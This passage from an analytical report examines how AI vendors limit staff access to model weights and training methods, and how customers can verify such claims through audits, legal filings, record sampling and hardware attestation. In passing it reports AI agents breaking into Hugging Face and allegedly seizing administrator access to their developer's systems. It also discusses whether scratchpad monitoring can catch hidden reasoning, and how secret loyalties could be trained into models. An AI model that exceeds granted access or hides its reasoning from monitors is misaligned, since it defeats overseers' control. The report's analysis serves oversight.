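Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument is coherent, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence of rapid progress, and Anthropic benefits commercially whenever it applies.

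Redactions are not always so damaging. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Companies also have reason to worry that reviewers will leak. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Six more people add little risk to a large restricted group, but an unfamiliar organisation's computers could add a good deal. Anthropic's solution, giving METR's staff company hardware,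 seems sensible and places almost no burden on the reviewers.

### Can a reviewer do without the architecture?

Anthropic lets its employees talk to METR about most things, but not about architecture, because it considers the risk of leaks too high. How much this weakens a risk assessment depends on the question METR is trying to answer.

Reviewers can probably investigate an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in without knowing the model's architecture. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wants, and architecture is not on the list. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also see how the model behaves after the company retrains it without parts of that data.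 Being able to run the model matters much more than knowing its architecture, but METR could not do so in its own inquiry because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

Architecture matters far more for the question that worried the three OpenAI researchers. An assessor can't tell whether monitoring will catch a misbehaving model without knowing whether the scratchpad contains most of the model's reasoning. If the architecture lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, the scratchpad might still look harmless while showing less of what produced the answer.

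Tests can make up for some of the missing information. A reviewer can stop the model from using its scratchpad and give it problems that earlier models could solve only with pages of written steps. If it still solves them, it is doing a lot of reasoning that nobody can read. But the test doesn't show what the hidden reasoning is about, and it gives no advance notice of a design the company plans to adopt next year.

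A company could narrow the gap without handing over the design. It could answer a few specific questions in writing, such as whether the model passes information from one step of its reasoning to the next in a form that people can't read. If a "yes" leaked, rivals would learn something, but much less than they would from the architecture. Or the company could admit one reviewer to the architecture compartment under the same agreement its employees sign. It is unclear whether Anthropic's agreement allows either. If it doesn't, METR's assessment of monitoring will depend on an assumption that METR can't fully check.

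### When the danger is the group itself

Another objection is that the people inside the group might misuse what only they know. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed argument of this kind. People trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems can do those people's work, a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems would need far fewer helpers. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve a particular person's interests while it appears to behave normally.

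Restricting access to a small group makes a secret loyalty in a model harder to detect. If two people control the last stage of training and nobody else can see their work, an odd batch of training examples can go unnoticed. Splitting the filtering of training data between teams, as *AI Integrity* suggests, has the same drawback, because an honest person on one team can't notice a problem in another team's work.

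The argument applies less well to other kinds of restriction. Thirty people may know a training recipe while thousands of employees and millions of customers use the model, so the thirty have no exclusive power to use it. The danger is greatest when the same few people control how the company trains a model, what instructions it follows and who can use it, and the company keeps the model's abilities secret from everyone else. There is no known case of a developer's staff giving a model a secret loyalty. The risk doesn't justify abandoning compartments, but it is a reason to make sure that no single compartment controls training, instructions and access.

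*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends both strong information security, partly to stop insiders from tampering with models, and more openness about what models can do. A company can follow both recommendations by letting only a few people alter the training data, requiring a second person to approve each change, and letting a larger group of reviewers inspect the changes. The larger group increases the risk of a leak but makes tampering much harder to hide.

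Reporting to governments would help too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report on the risk of employees or contractors with privileged access misusing, stealing or maliciously altering internal models. Most of the detail would go confidentially to regulators, since a malicious insider could exploit a published description of the defences. California already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes.

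### Whom a member can tell

All these objections are easier to answer if members of a restricted group can report a danger without losing their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2, one level below formal compartments, so a company that follows the scale in order will have a way for staff to report problems before it divides them into separate groups. This also helps security, because an employee with a trusted way to raise a concern has less reason to take it to a journalist.

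If the person who receives complaints isn't cleared to know a secret, an employee can't describe a problem with it without breaking the rules. At least one person outside the project's management therefore needs permission to hear about every compartment and a way to reach the board.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also offers some protection. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and they can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a protected report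 contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The act would probably have covered much of Korbak's and Balesni's work, but it does not list outside nonprofits such as METR or Redwood as recipients, so it would not have protected a conversation with Greenblatt on any subject. Balesni's discussions with a board member and an executive are more likely to qualify, but a court would still have to decide whether a design that hides a model's reasoning is a specific and substantial danger or only a worrying trend. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking, and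 no law forbids building a model whose reasoning is hard to read.

Anonymity also protects people less in a small group. If ten people know about a design and one of them sends the board an unsigned warning, the managers have ten suspects. A short access list makes complaints easier to trace, as well as leaks. Making several safety specialists in each compartment responsible for reporting problems would help, because a warning would then look like part of somebody's job.

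## What reports, certificates and public filings show a customer

A hospital that wants more than one sentence in a questionnaire can get several documents about an AI vendor without special negotiation. Large vendors have auditors' reports and security certificates ready for customers, and the law requires the biggest developers to publish how they manage dangerous models. Most of these documents exist for other purposes, such as reassuring customers about their data, so the hospital has to check whether each one covers the systems where the vendor keeps its weights and training recipes.

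### The accountant's report

Business customers usually ask first for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls. Management writes much of the report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, management describes the system and asserts that the description is fair and the controls suitable. The accountant then gives an opinion and, in some engagements, lists the tests and their results. The company chooses which of five categories of criteria to include: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

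A Type 1 report covers the design of an organization's controls on a single date. METR, the nonprofit that reviews AI developers, has published its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025). The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed on 1 August 2025 to meet its commitments "if its controls operated effectively". One of those controls is a quarterly access review. The auditor judged this review a suitable precaution but did not test whether METR carried it out every quarter.

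The auditor signed the opinion in December 2025, but it covered one day in August and gave only "reasonable assurance" about the design. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, but because the opinion was so limited, the theft doesn't make it wrong.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, and a longer period gives stronger evidence. The *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) of QuesTek, an American materials-design company, covers 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. A quarterly control would have run about once in that time, so the auditor could hardly tell whether the company performed it regularly. OpenAI's latest report covers a full year, from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, according to the OpenAI trust portal.

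Even a report that covers a full year is soon out of date. In July 2026, Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's shared code repository, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both events happened just after the period ended, so customers will have to wait for the next report to see how an auditor assesses them. Attackers stole credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices in May, within the period, so a customer with access to the report could look at how OpenAI and its auditor dealt with that attack.

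### Where the auditor's work stops

A SOC 2 report covers a system that the company defines. METR's report covers the production platform on which it runs its tests of AI models. It excludes developers' own test environments, non-production accounts and anything that supports the platform only indirectly. METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services, and the auditor assumed that Amazon's controls work without examining them.

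If an AI developer drew its boundary the same way, the report would cover the service that answers the hospital's prompts. It would not cover the research code, the notes on failed experiments or the computers that train the next model. This isn't necessarily evasion, because a SOC 2 examination tests whether the company's controls are good enough to meet its commitments to customers, and few customers have a contract that mentions the training recipe. A vendor could therefore receive a clean opinion even if every employee could read the recipe.

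The hospital may still learn something from the report about staff who handle secrets. The service can't answer a prompt without a copy of the weights, so the place where that copy is stored is probably within the boundary. Some controls also apply to the whole company. METR's list includes background checks, confidentiality agreements and security training, which at an AI developer would normally cover researchers as well as support staff. If the vendor claims that its restricted group is small, trained and approved, a SOC 2 report is therefore better evidence of the training and approval than of the size.

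The exact wording of those controls also matters. METR requires new employees to finish security training within thirty days of being hired, so they may have access to some systems for weeks before they are trained. This rule is common, but a vendor that uses it shouldn't tell customers that staff complete training before they see anything sensitive.

A reader should also compare the company's description of itself with its list of controls. METR describes protecting its partners' most sensitive information, such as the existence of unreleased models, with code names, information silos within teams and short retention periods, which are an early form of compartmentalisation. But the controls listed under the criteria for granting and removing access cover measures such as job roles, authorised staff, passwords, encryption and quarterly reviews, and don't mention code names or silos. In a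 Type 2 report, the auditor tests the listed controls, so a practice that appears only in the description may get much less scrutiny.

### Reading one entry

The most useful part of a Type 2 report is the long table near the end, where the auditor lists each control, how they tested it and what they found. The entry below and the vendor, Larkfield AI, are invented.

| Part of the entry | Invented text |
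|---|---|
| Criterion | CC6.3: access follows people's roles and the principle of least privilege |
| Control | Managers review access to in-scope systems every quarter. Administrators remove any permission a manager rejects within five working days. |
| Auditor's test | Inspected the records of two quarterly reviews. For 25 rejected permissions, compared the date of rejection with the date of removal. |
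| Result | Exception: administrators removed 3 of the 25 permissions late, after 19 to 41 days. |
| Management's response | Administrators had removed these permissions by hand. The system now removes them automatically. |

The hospital should first check what "in-scope systems" means in Larkfield's description. If the description lists the service customers use, its databases and the store that holds the weights of released models, the entry is evidence about who can reach those weights, but not about who can reach the research repository, where the recipe is.

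The control requires managers to decide whether each person still needs access, but it sets no limit on how many people may have it. A company where 900 employees can open the weight store would meet the control if their managers approved each one.

The auditor's verb shows how strong the test was. "Inquired" means the auditor only asked somebody, "inspected" means they looked at records, and "reperformed" means they carried out the control again themselves to check the result. Here the auditor inspected records, comparing two dates for each permission, which is a fairly good test of whether the removals happened on time. It doesn't test whether the managers made sensible decisions, because a manager who approved every name without considering it would leave much the same records.

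The auditor found that three of 25 access removals, or 12 percent, were late, so some people kept access for up to six weeks after their managers had decided they no longer needed it.

Management writes the response, and the auditor generally gives no opinion on it. Evidence that Larkfield's automatic system works would come in the following year's report. The overall opinion could still be favourable, because an auditor can decide that the criterion was met despite a few exceptions. The accounting firm KPMG notes that SOC 2 reports highlight such exceptions, but a hospital that reads only the opinion at the front will miss them.

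To support the claim about a small trained group, the entry would have to name training code and design documents as protected. It would also need a control that limits how many people have access, such as requiring the owner to approve every addition and justify any growth in the group.

### ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks whether a company has a working system for identifying its security risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. The customer usually receives a one- or two-page certificate that gives the company's name, the dates and a short scope statement. The certificate lists no tests or exceptions, so the reader learns much less from it than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

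The statement of applicability is more informative. In it, the company lists the security controls it considers necessary and explains why it left out any others in the standard's annex. The annex to the 2022 edition has 93 controls, several of which are relevant to development secrets, including those on access rights, powerful accounts, source code, staff screening, confidentiality agreements and preventing data leaks.

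If a vendor's statement lists the source-code control as applied, the hospital learns that the vendor manages who can read and change the code within the certificate's scope. The vendor could satisfy that control with one repository open to every engineer, if it had considered and accepted the risk. An omission would be more revealing, because a software company would struggle to justify leaving that control out. Vendors may be slower to hand over the statement than the certificate, but it is worth asking for.

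ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers the management of AI. It is less relevant to the hospital's question, though its subject makes it sound more so. A company certified under it has policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing how its AI systems might affect people. The certificate doesn't show that any model is safe or that the company protects its weights or recipes to any particular level, and even a developer that gave away all its know-how could hold one.

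Anthropic has this certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The accreditation is worth checking because it means the board oversees the certifier, but it doesn't widen what the certifier examined.

### A checklist for model developers

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 was designed with AI training in mind. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, has tried to fill the gap with its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for companies that build or use AI. In June 2026 it released instructions for auditing companies that train models, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). These controls bear most directly on a restricted group:

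| Control | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|
| IAM-16, need to know | Policies define "access limits for model design, hyperparameters, and architecture blueprints"; staff can open only the components their roles require |
| IAM-05, least privilege | Permissions match people's jobs, and the company removes outdated ones |
| IAM-08, access review | The company periodically reviews access to training data and model files, at least once a year |
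| IAM-09, separate privileged roles | "no individual holds access to both raw training data and production models" |
| IAM-10, privileged access | Powerful permissions last for a limited time, with short-term tokens for critical operations |
| HRS-12, training | People who can reach weights or training data have security training suited to their roles |
| A&A-02, independent audit | Outside audits cover training environments and data pipelines as well as the finished service |

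IAM-16 explicitly covers algorithmic insights, which most security standards cover only by implication. An auditor who followed it would ask a developer why an employee could read a training recipe that her job didn't require. It doesn't limit how many people can have access, so a developer could pass with a thousand people whose roles plausibly require the recipe.

Checking the audit's scope may be even more useful to a buyer. A hospital can ask its vendor whether the latest SOC 2 report covers the training environment and expect a short factual answer. If the answer is no, the hospital knows not to treat that report as evidence of how well the recipe is protected.

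One of the Alliance's example policies lets only senior data scientists open the weights, after an annual refresher course. An auditor can confirm from the records that everybody took the course. Judging whether it changed anyone's behaviour is harder, and the phishing trials give little reason to assume that it did.

The guidelines are weaker on AI agents. IAM-18 requires companies to restrict agents to the tools they need for a task, in line with need-to-know. But its steps for auditing model developers mostly cover whether users consented to the use of their data in training and whether the company can remove their records later. An auditor who followed only those steps could finish without finding out which files an agent can read. IAM-03 helps a little because it calls for an inventory that separates people, service accounts and AI agents, which a developer could use to count the agents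 that its headcount leaves out.

A vendor that mentions audit guidelines has not necessarily been audited. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR, which includes companies' own answers to a questionnaire and the results of outside assessments. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes the company's data protection practices as being in line with STAR, SOC 2 and several ISO standards, in a sentence that doesn't separate what an outsider has checked from what OpenAI has concluded for itself. A buyer would have to look at the registry entry to find out.

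### What California makes developers publish

SB 53, the California act that protects some whistleblowers, also requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This requirement applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A developer that reaches the same capability with less computing is outside the act.

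One of the ten subjects the framework has to cover is how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This is useful to a customer because it explicitly covers insiders and tampering. The act doesn't define "unreleased", but the word most naturally covers weights that the developer hasn't made public, even if customers can use the model. The ten subjects don't include training recipes.

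The act requires the developer to describe its approach to protecting weights but doesn't set a minimum standard. A company could apparently satisfy this requirement by stating, as Anthropic's voluntary standard in effect does, that it doesn't try to protect weights from its most privileged employees. Once the company has published a framework, it must comply with it. It can change the framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

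Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments added the good-faith exemption and lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For a company just large enough to come under these rules, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

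Some false answers on the hospital's questionnaire are therefore riskier for the vendor than others. If the vendor's framework commits it to requiring a colleague's approval for access to weights, and it falsely tells the hospital that it follows that rule, it may have broken the act. If it falsely claims that only thirty people know its training methods, the act probably doesn't apply, because that claim is about commercial secrets. The hospital would have to rely on its contract or on general law against misleading customers.

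Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has attracted most of the public attention, but Anthropic calls it voluntary. Anthropic has a legal duty to follow a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy SB 53 and which also covers weight protection. A false statement about the voluntary policy could still break the more general ban on false statements if it concerned catastrophic risk.

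The act lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without giving it away, so a customer at least learns that something is missing. They must also keep the original for five years.

Customers are unlikely to learn about thefts from incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An employee selling a copy of the weights would not qualify on its own if nobody was hurt. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summaries the office will publish from January 2027 will leave out the companies' names.

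### The European code

Developers that sell general-purpose models in the European Union can sign and follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of the safety document that a signatory might produce, and it marks which parts come from the code and which from SB 53. Its summary of the security measures includes encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them and reducing the threat from insiders.

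To counter insider threats, the code lists background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights, and training in how to recognise and report such threats. Of the documents a customer might consult, the code comes closest to the claim that staff are "trained and approved". But these measures concern the weights, so a signatory could vet everyone who can open the weight files and still leave its recipes in a shared repository.

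Developers don't have to apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption is sensible for a rule about large-scale harm, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It matters more to a customer such as a hospital that has had a weaker model adjusted on its own letters, because the downloadable model doesn't contain them. The hospital would have to rely on its contract and data-protection law to protect the letters.

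Customers also see less of these documents than of California's. METR's sample provides for publishing summaries of the framework and the reports on individual models, where necessary, so a customer may find a mention of insider threats but not the measures taken against them.

### Enforcement so far

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These allegations have not been proven.

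The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The allegations still resemble what SB 53 forbids. The state says OpenAI assured people that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. A breach of another statute can also count as a violation of the unfair-competition law, so SB 53 may still play a part. SB 53's absence from the caption suggests that the older unfair-competition law is at least as useful to a prosecutor, perhaps because it has no compute threshold and isn't limited to catastrophic risk.

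This helps the hospital a little. A law against misleading business practices can apply to any statement a company makes to win customers, including one about who can see its know-how. But no state has tested that in an AI case about staff access, and the current suit is about escaped agents.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents once compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Administrators can often change who is on an access list, so if the allegation is true, even an accurate list of authorised staff might not have shown which people or agents could open the files.

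The California attorney general's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, while it monitored the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state's complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major laboratory faces the same challenge (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Whoever is right, a hospital has far less power to demand records than a state with subpoenas, and should allow for the possibility that what a vendor volunteers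 is incomplete.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the theory behind SB 53 is that companies are trusted to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies then verify the claims. The rules for companies are in place, but the report says California still needs to strengthen the organisations that could evaluate and assess developers. Officials receive summaries and incident reports, but the act doesn't provide for anyone to check a developer's access lists. New York and Illinois have also enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

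Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. It does not appear to have fined any of them over insider security yet.

### What two vendors offer

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a table of audit programmes for eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT for Healthcare, the API Platform and Codex. Six of the products have ticks for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 (a related privacy standard), and the other two have ticks for two of the three. A second table covers products for the US government. Customers with an account on the trust portal can download the SOC 2 report.

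Every row in the grid is something OpenAI sells. There is no row for the clusters that train its models, its research repositories or the place where it keeps unreleased weights. Some of the audited controls may well apply to them, but a customer would have to read the system description in the report to find out.

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products, and customers can request copies through its portal. It also offers a configuration for customers who must comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A US hospital will need that configuration for its letters, but the configuration concerns patients' data rather than Anthropic's secrets.

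Neither list includes the number of people who can access the company's model weights or training methods. Anthropic came closest when it used the phrase "relatively small" in the change log of its voluntary policy, but that could mean twenty people or two hundred.

A company worried about helping attackers could publish a range for the number of people with access, which would reveal almost nothing because attackers need names. An exact and current number could help them a little, since a sudden rise might show that a project had become important. A range would still be useful to customers, because a vendor could honestly call a group of 50 or a group of 500 small. If each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a year, the larger group is about eight times as likely to have at least one compromise.

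## How a customer can test the claim

The hospital's vendor says that only a small group of trained and approved employees can see the information it uses to build its models. To test this claim, the hospital has to replace each vague word with a statement that could turn out to be false. "See" could mean opening a file, copying it or changing it. The vendor doesn't say how many people are in the group or when they were trained, and "employees" may leave out many of the people with access.

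### A checklist of testable statements

Larkfield AI, the invented vendor with the late access removals, might give either set of answers in this table. Its numbers are also invented.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assets? | "Our sensitive intellectual property" | Released weights, unreleased weights, training code and design documents, each with its own access list | The list of assets, with an owner for each |
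| How many people? | "A small number" | 20 to 50 for weights and 100 to 200 for training code, counted from system permissions on 1 December | A count that an administrator runs while a reviewer watches |
| Who counts? | "Our employees" | Employees, administrators, contractors and suppliers' staff, with a separate count of AI agents' credentials | An inventory of accounts that separates people, programs and agents |
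| Who approves access? | "Management" | The asset's owner, plus a second person for weights; nobody approves their own request | Approval records for a random sample of grants |
| When does access end? | "Promptly" | Within one business day of a transfer or departure | Departure dates from personnel records, next to removal times from the system |
| What does the system log? | "We monitor our systems" | Each time anyone opens or copies a restricted file, under a named person or an approved program; the company keeps the log for a year | The log entry for a test access |
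| What training, and when? | "All staff complete annual training" | A briefing on the compartment's rules before first access, repeated every year | Training dates next to first-access dates; short interviews with members |
| Who rechecks the list? | "We review access regularly" | The owner, every quarter, with a recorded reason for each name that stays | Records of the last two reviews and the names removed |

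A strong answer is one the hospital can check, though it may not be reassuring. A vendor that admits that 400 people can open its training code, and explains how it counted them, has given a stronger answer than a vendor that says "very few".

OpenAI demands many of the same things from its subcontractors. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires them to name, at least 15 days before work starts, everyone who will have access to OpenAI's confidential data, and to update the list within 24 hours of a staffing change. Before getting access, those people must finish any training OpenAI requires. The subcontractor must end access within one business day after someone leaves or changes role, review permissions at least quarterly, and link every privileged action to a named person or an approved service account.

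These terms show that a large AI company considers such questions reasonable when it is the one asking, though they are not evidence that OpenAI treats its own researchers the same way. A vendor could reply that the comparison is unfair because OpenAI is protecting its own information, while the hospital doesn't own the training recipe. This objection is good for the recipe but weaker for the weights of a model the hospital relies on, because theft of the weights or tampering with them could harm the hospital directly.

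The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, has a standard on evidence that helps in judging the answers. Under that standard, *AS 1105*, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to show that a control works, and evidence an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. The standard is for financial audits, but the reasoning also applies to a completed questionnaire, which is only a written form of asking the staff.

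Two tests on a video call would give the hospital much better evidence. In the first, an employee outside the restricted group tries to open a restricted file while the reviewer watches, and the system should refuse. In the second, a member of the group opens a harmless file in the same location, and an administrator finds the entry in the log. Each test takes a few minutes at most and reveals no secrets. The tests show only how the system behaved that day, when the staff knew someone was watching. The PCAOB also points out this weakness of observation.

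The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to test training by interviewing staff as well as checking completion records. A reviewer could ask two members of the group what they would say if a friend at another company asked why their last experiment failed. Whether they hesitate would be better evidence of how well the training worked than a certificate.

### Sampling the access records

A small group can produce many access records. Suppose Larkfield has 50 people in its restricted group, and its just-in-time access system issued 2,000 temporary permissions last year. A reviewer can't investigate all of them, so they check a random sample.

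The reviewer first has to decide what makes an access grant improper. A grant might be improper because nobody approved it in advance, the wrong person approved it, the task didn't require it, or the recipient hadn't finished the training. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 grants, or 5 percent, are improper. Each grant the reviewer draws then has a 95 percent chance of being proper. The chance that all 25 grants in a sample are proper is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent, so the sample has about a 72 percent chance of including at least one improper grant.

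To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, the reviewer needs a sample of size n such that 0.95^n is no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.95 gives 58.4, so the sample must be 59 grants. The chance depends heavily on how common the problem is:

| Grants checked | 10% improper | 5% improper | 1% improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 72% | 22% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
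| 299 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula treats the draws as independent, so it slightly understates the chance of finding a problem when the sample is a large share of the total.

If all 25 grants are proper, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of improper grants is below about 11 percent. That limit would still allow more than 200 improper grants a year. If the reviewer samples 59 grants and all are proper, the limit falls to about 5 percent.

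Sampling is a good way to find a careless approval process, but it will probably miss a thief, who may need only one of the 2,000 permissions.

The reviewer should check every member rather than a sample, because with only 50 names it is easy to confirm that each had a reason to join, an approval and a training date. The PCAOB lists a small number of important items as one situation in which an auditor might test everything.

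### Why the vendor shouldn't prepare the list

Suppose Larkfield's security manager offers to save time by preparing a spreadsheet of last year's grants, and she builds it honestly from the approved requests. But 60 of the 100 improper grants never had a request, because administrators added people directly to get an urgent job done. No sample drawn from the spreadsheet can include those 60, however large it is. The other 40 make up about 2 percent of the 1,940 grants on the spreadsheet, so a sample of 25 now has only a 41 percent chance of including one. If all the improper grants had bypassed the request system, the chance would be zero.

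The access grants most likely to be improper are also the least likely to appear in the official paperwork, so even a spreadsheet compiled honestly can miss them. A dishonest manager could also delete embarrassing rows.

The population is the full set of records from which auditors draw a sample. Schneider Downs' *Information Produced by the Entity (IPE) 101* (2024) describes it as a report that the system generates. Such a report can be incomplete if somebody has filtered it, so the reviewer should read the query's conditions, watch an administrator run it, and write down the time and the number of rows. The query has to include permissions that people inherit from a wider team, as well as administrators, service accounts and AI agents.

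The reviewer then compares the result with a second source, such as the log of who opened the repository. If anybody appears in the log but not in the list of permissions, the list is incomplete. The reviewer should pick the random numbers only after the list is final, so that nobody at Larkfield can tidy up the chosen records first.

The reviewer can also start from the personnel records, taking everyone who left the project last year and checking the system for permissions that are still active. A sample of recent approvals would miss leftover access of the kind that Jasmine Wang says OpenAI never removed.

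### What attestation can prove

A determined vendor could still alter its own records. Attestation relies on hardware instead. It is cryptographic proof of which software is running on a machine, and some server processors can produce it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the version in AMD's chips, explains the process in detail. In outline, this is what would happen when the hospital's computer connects to a vendor's model:

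1. As the server starts, a security processor in the chip calculates a digest of the software it loads. A digest is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one byte changes.
2. The hospital's computer sends the server a random number, so that the server can't answer with an old report.
3. The chip produces a report containing the digest, the versions of its own internal software, and a value calculated from the random number and the server's encryption key.
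4. The chip signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it.
5. The hospital's computer uses AMD's certificates to check the signature, then compares the digest with the one it expects.
6. If everything matches, it sends the letter over a connection that only the checked server can decrypt.

The digest covers only what the server loads at the start. A model's weights usually load from a disk later, so the software has to check them itself. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose software includes digests of the correct weight files and won't start the model unless the files match. Since the chip's digest covers that software, the hospital also gets evidence that nobody has swapped or altered the weights. This is probably the most useful thing attestation offers a customer worried about tampering.

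Attestation identifies the software without showing that it is safe. The hospital, or an expert it trusts, can examine a published program and compute its digest. If the program is secret, the hospital has to accept the digest the vendor supplies, and learns only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

Imamura proposes a way round this that uses two programs anyone can inspect, both running on protected hardware. One turns the vendor's secret source code into the finished program and signs a statement linking the digest of the source code to the digest of the finished program. The other runs agreed security tests on the same source code and signs the results. By checking both statements, a customer learns, without seeing the source code, that the running program was built from code that produced those results.

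So far Imamura has tried only the testing half, with an automated scanner that looks for security flaws in Python programs. The scheme also can't stop a vendor from running many tests and showing customers only the favourable ones. The paper advises customers to specify which tests they want, which is good advice for human audits too.

The hardware can also fail. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing key from one generation of AMD chips. This let them forge attestation reports. AMD patched the initial flaw.

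Several companies already use attestation for AI. Apple built Private Cloud Compute for requests that are too demanding for a phone, and in 2026 it began extending the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, customers' devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple will publish the programs for outsiders to inspect. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits objected that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys in the original design, which limited what users could conclude. The newer design partly addresses this objection by using hardware from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components, but Apple still decides which software its devices trust.

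*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists smaller providers that offer the technique in production, as well as a preview from Microsoft's Azure and a design paper by Anthropic. It reports that the encrypted link between processor and graphics chip slows a small language model by less than 7 percent and a large one hardly at all, so speed is a weak reason for leaving it out.

Most of these systems are meant to hide customers' prompts from the people who run the servers, but the same technique could support part of a claim about a restricted group. If Larkfield published the software that runs its model, and experts confirmed that it gave administrators no way to log in or copy the weights, attestation would show that this software was running on the server answering the hospital's letters. Larkfield's staff could still copy the weights from the storage system or the training cluster, unless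 Larkfield protected those the same way.

Attestation can't show who knows a training method. It could prove that a locked machine stores the training recipe, but many researchers may have read the recipe on another computer, discussed it or written it themselves. The customer would have to rely on access records, interviews and the vendor's honesty.

### Staff-access logs from cloud providers

Large cloud providers already let customers see some of what the provider's staff do. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes a log that records when Google's staff access a customer's data. Each entry gives the resource, the action, the time and the reason, along with the person's location, employer and job category.

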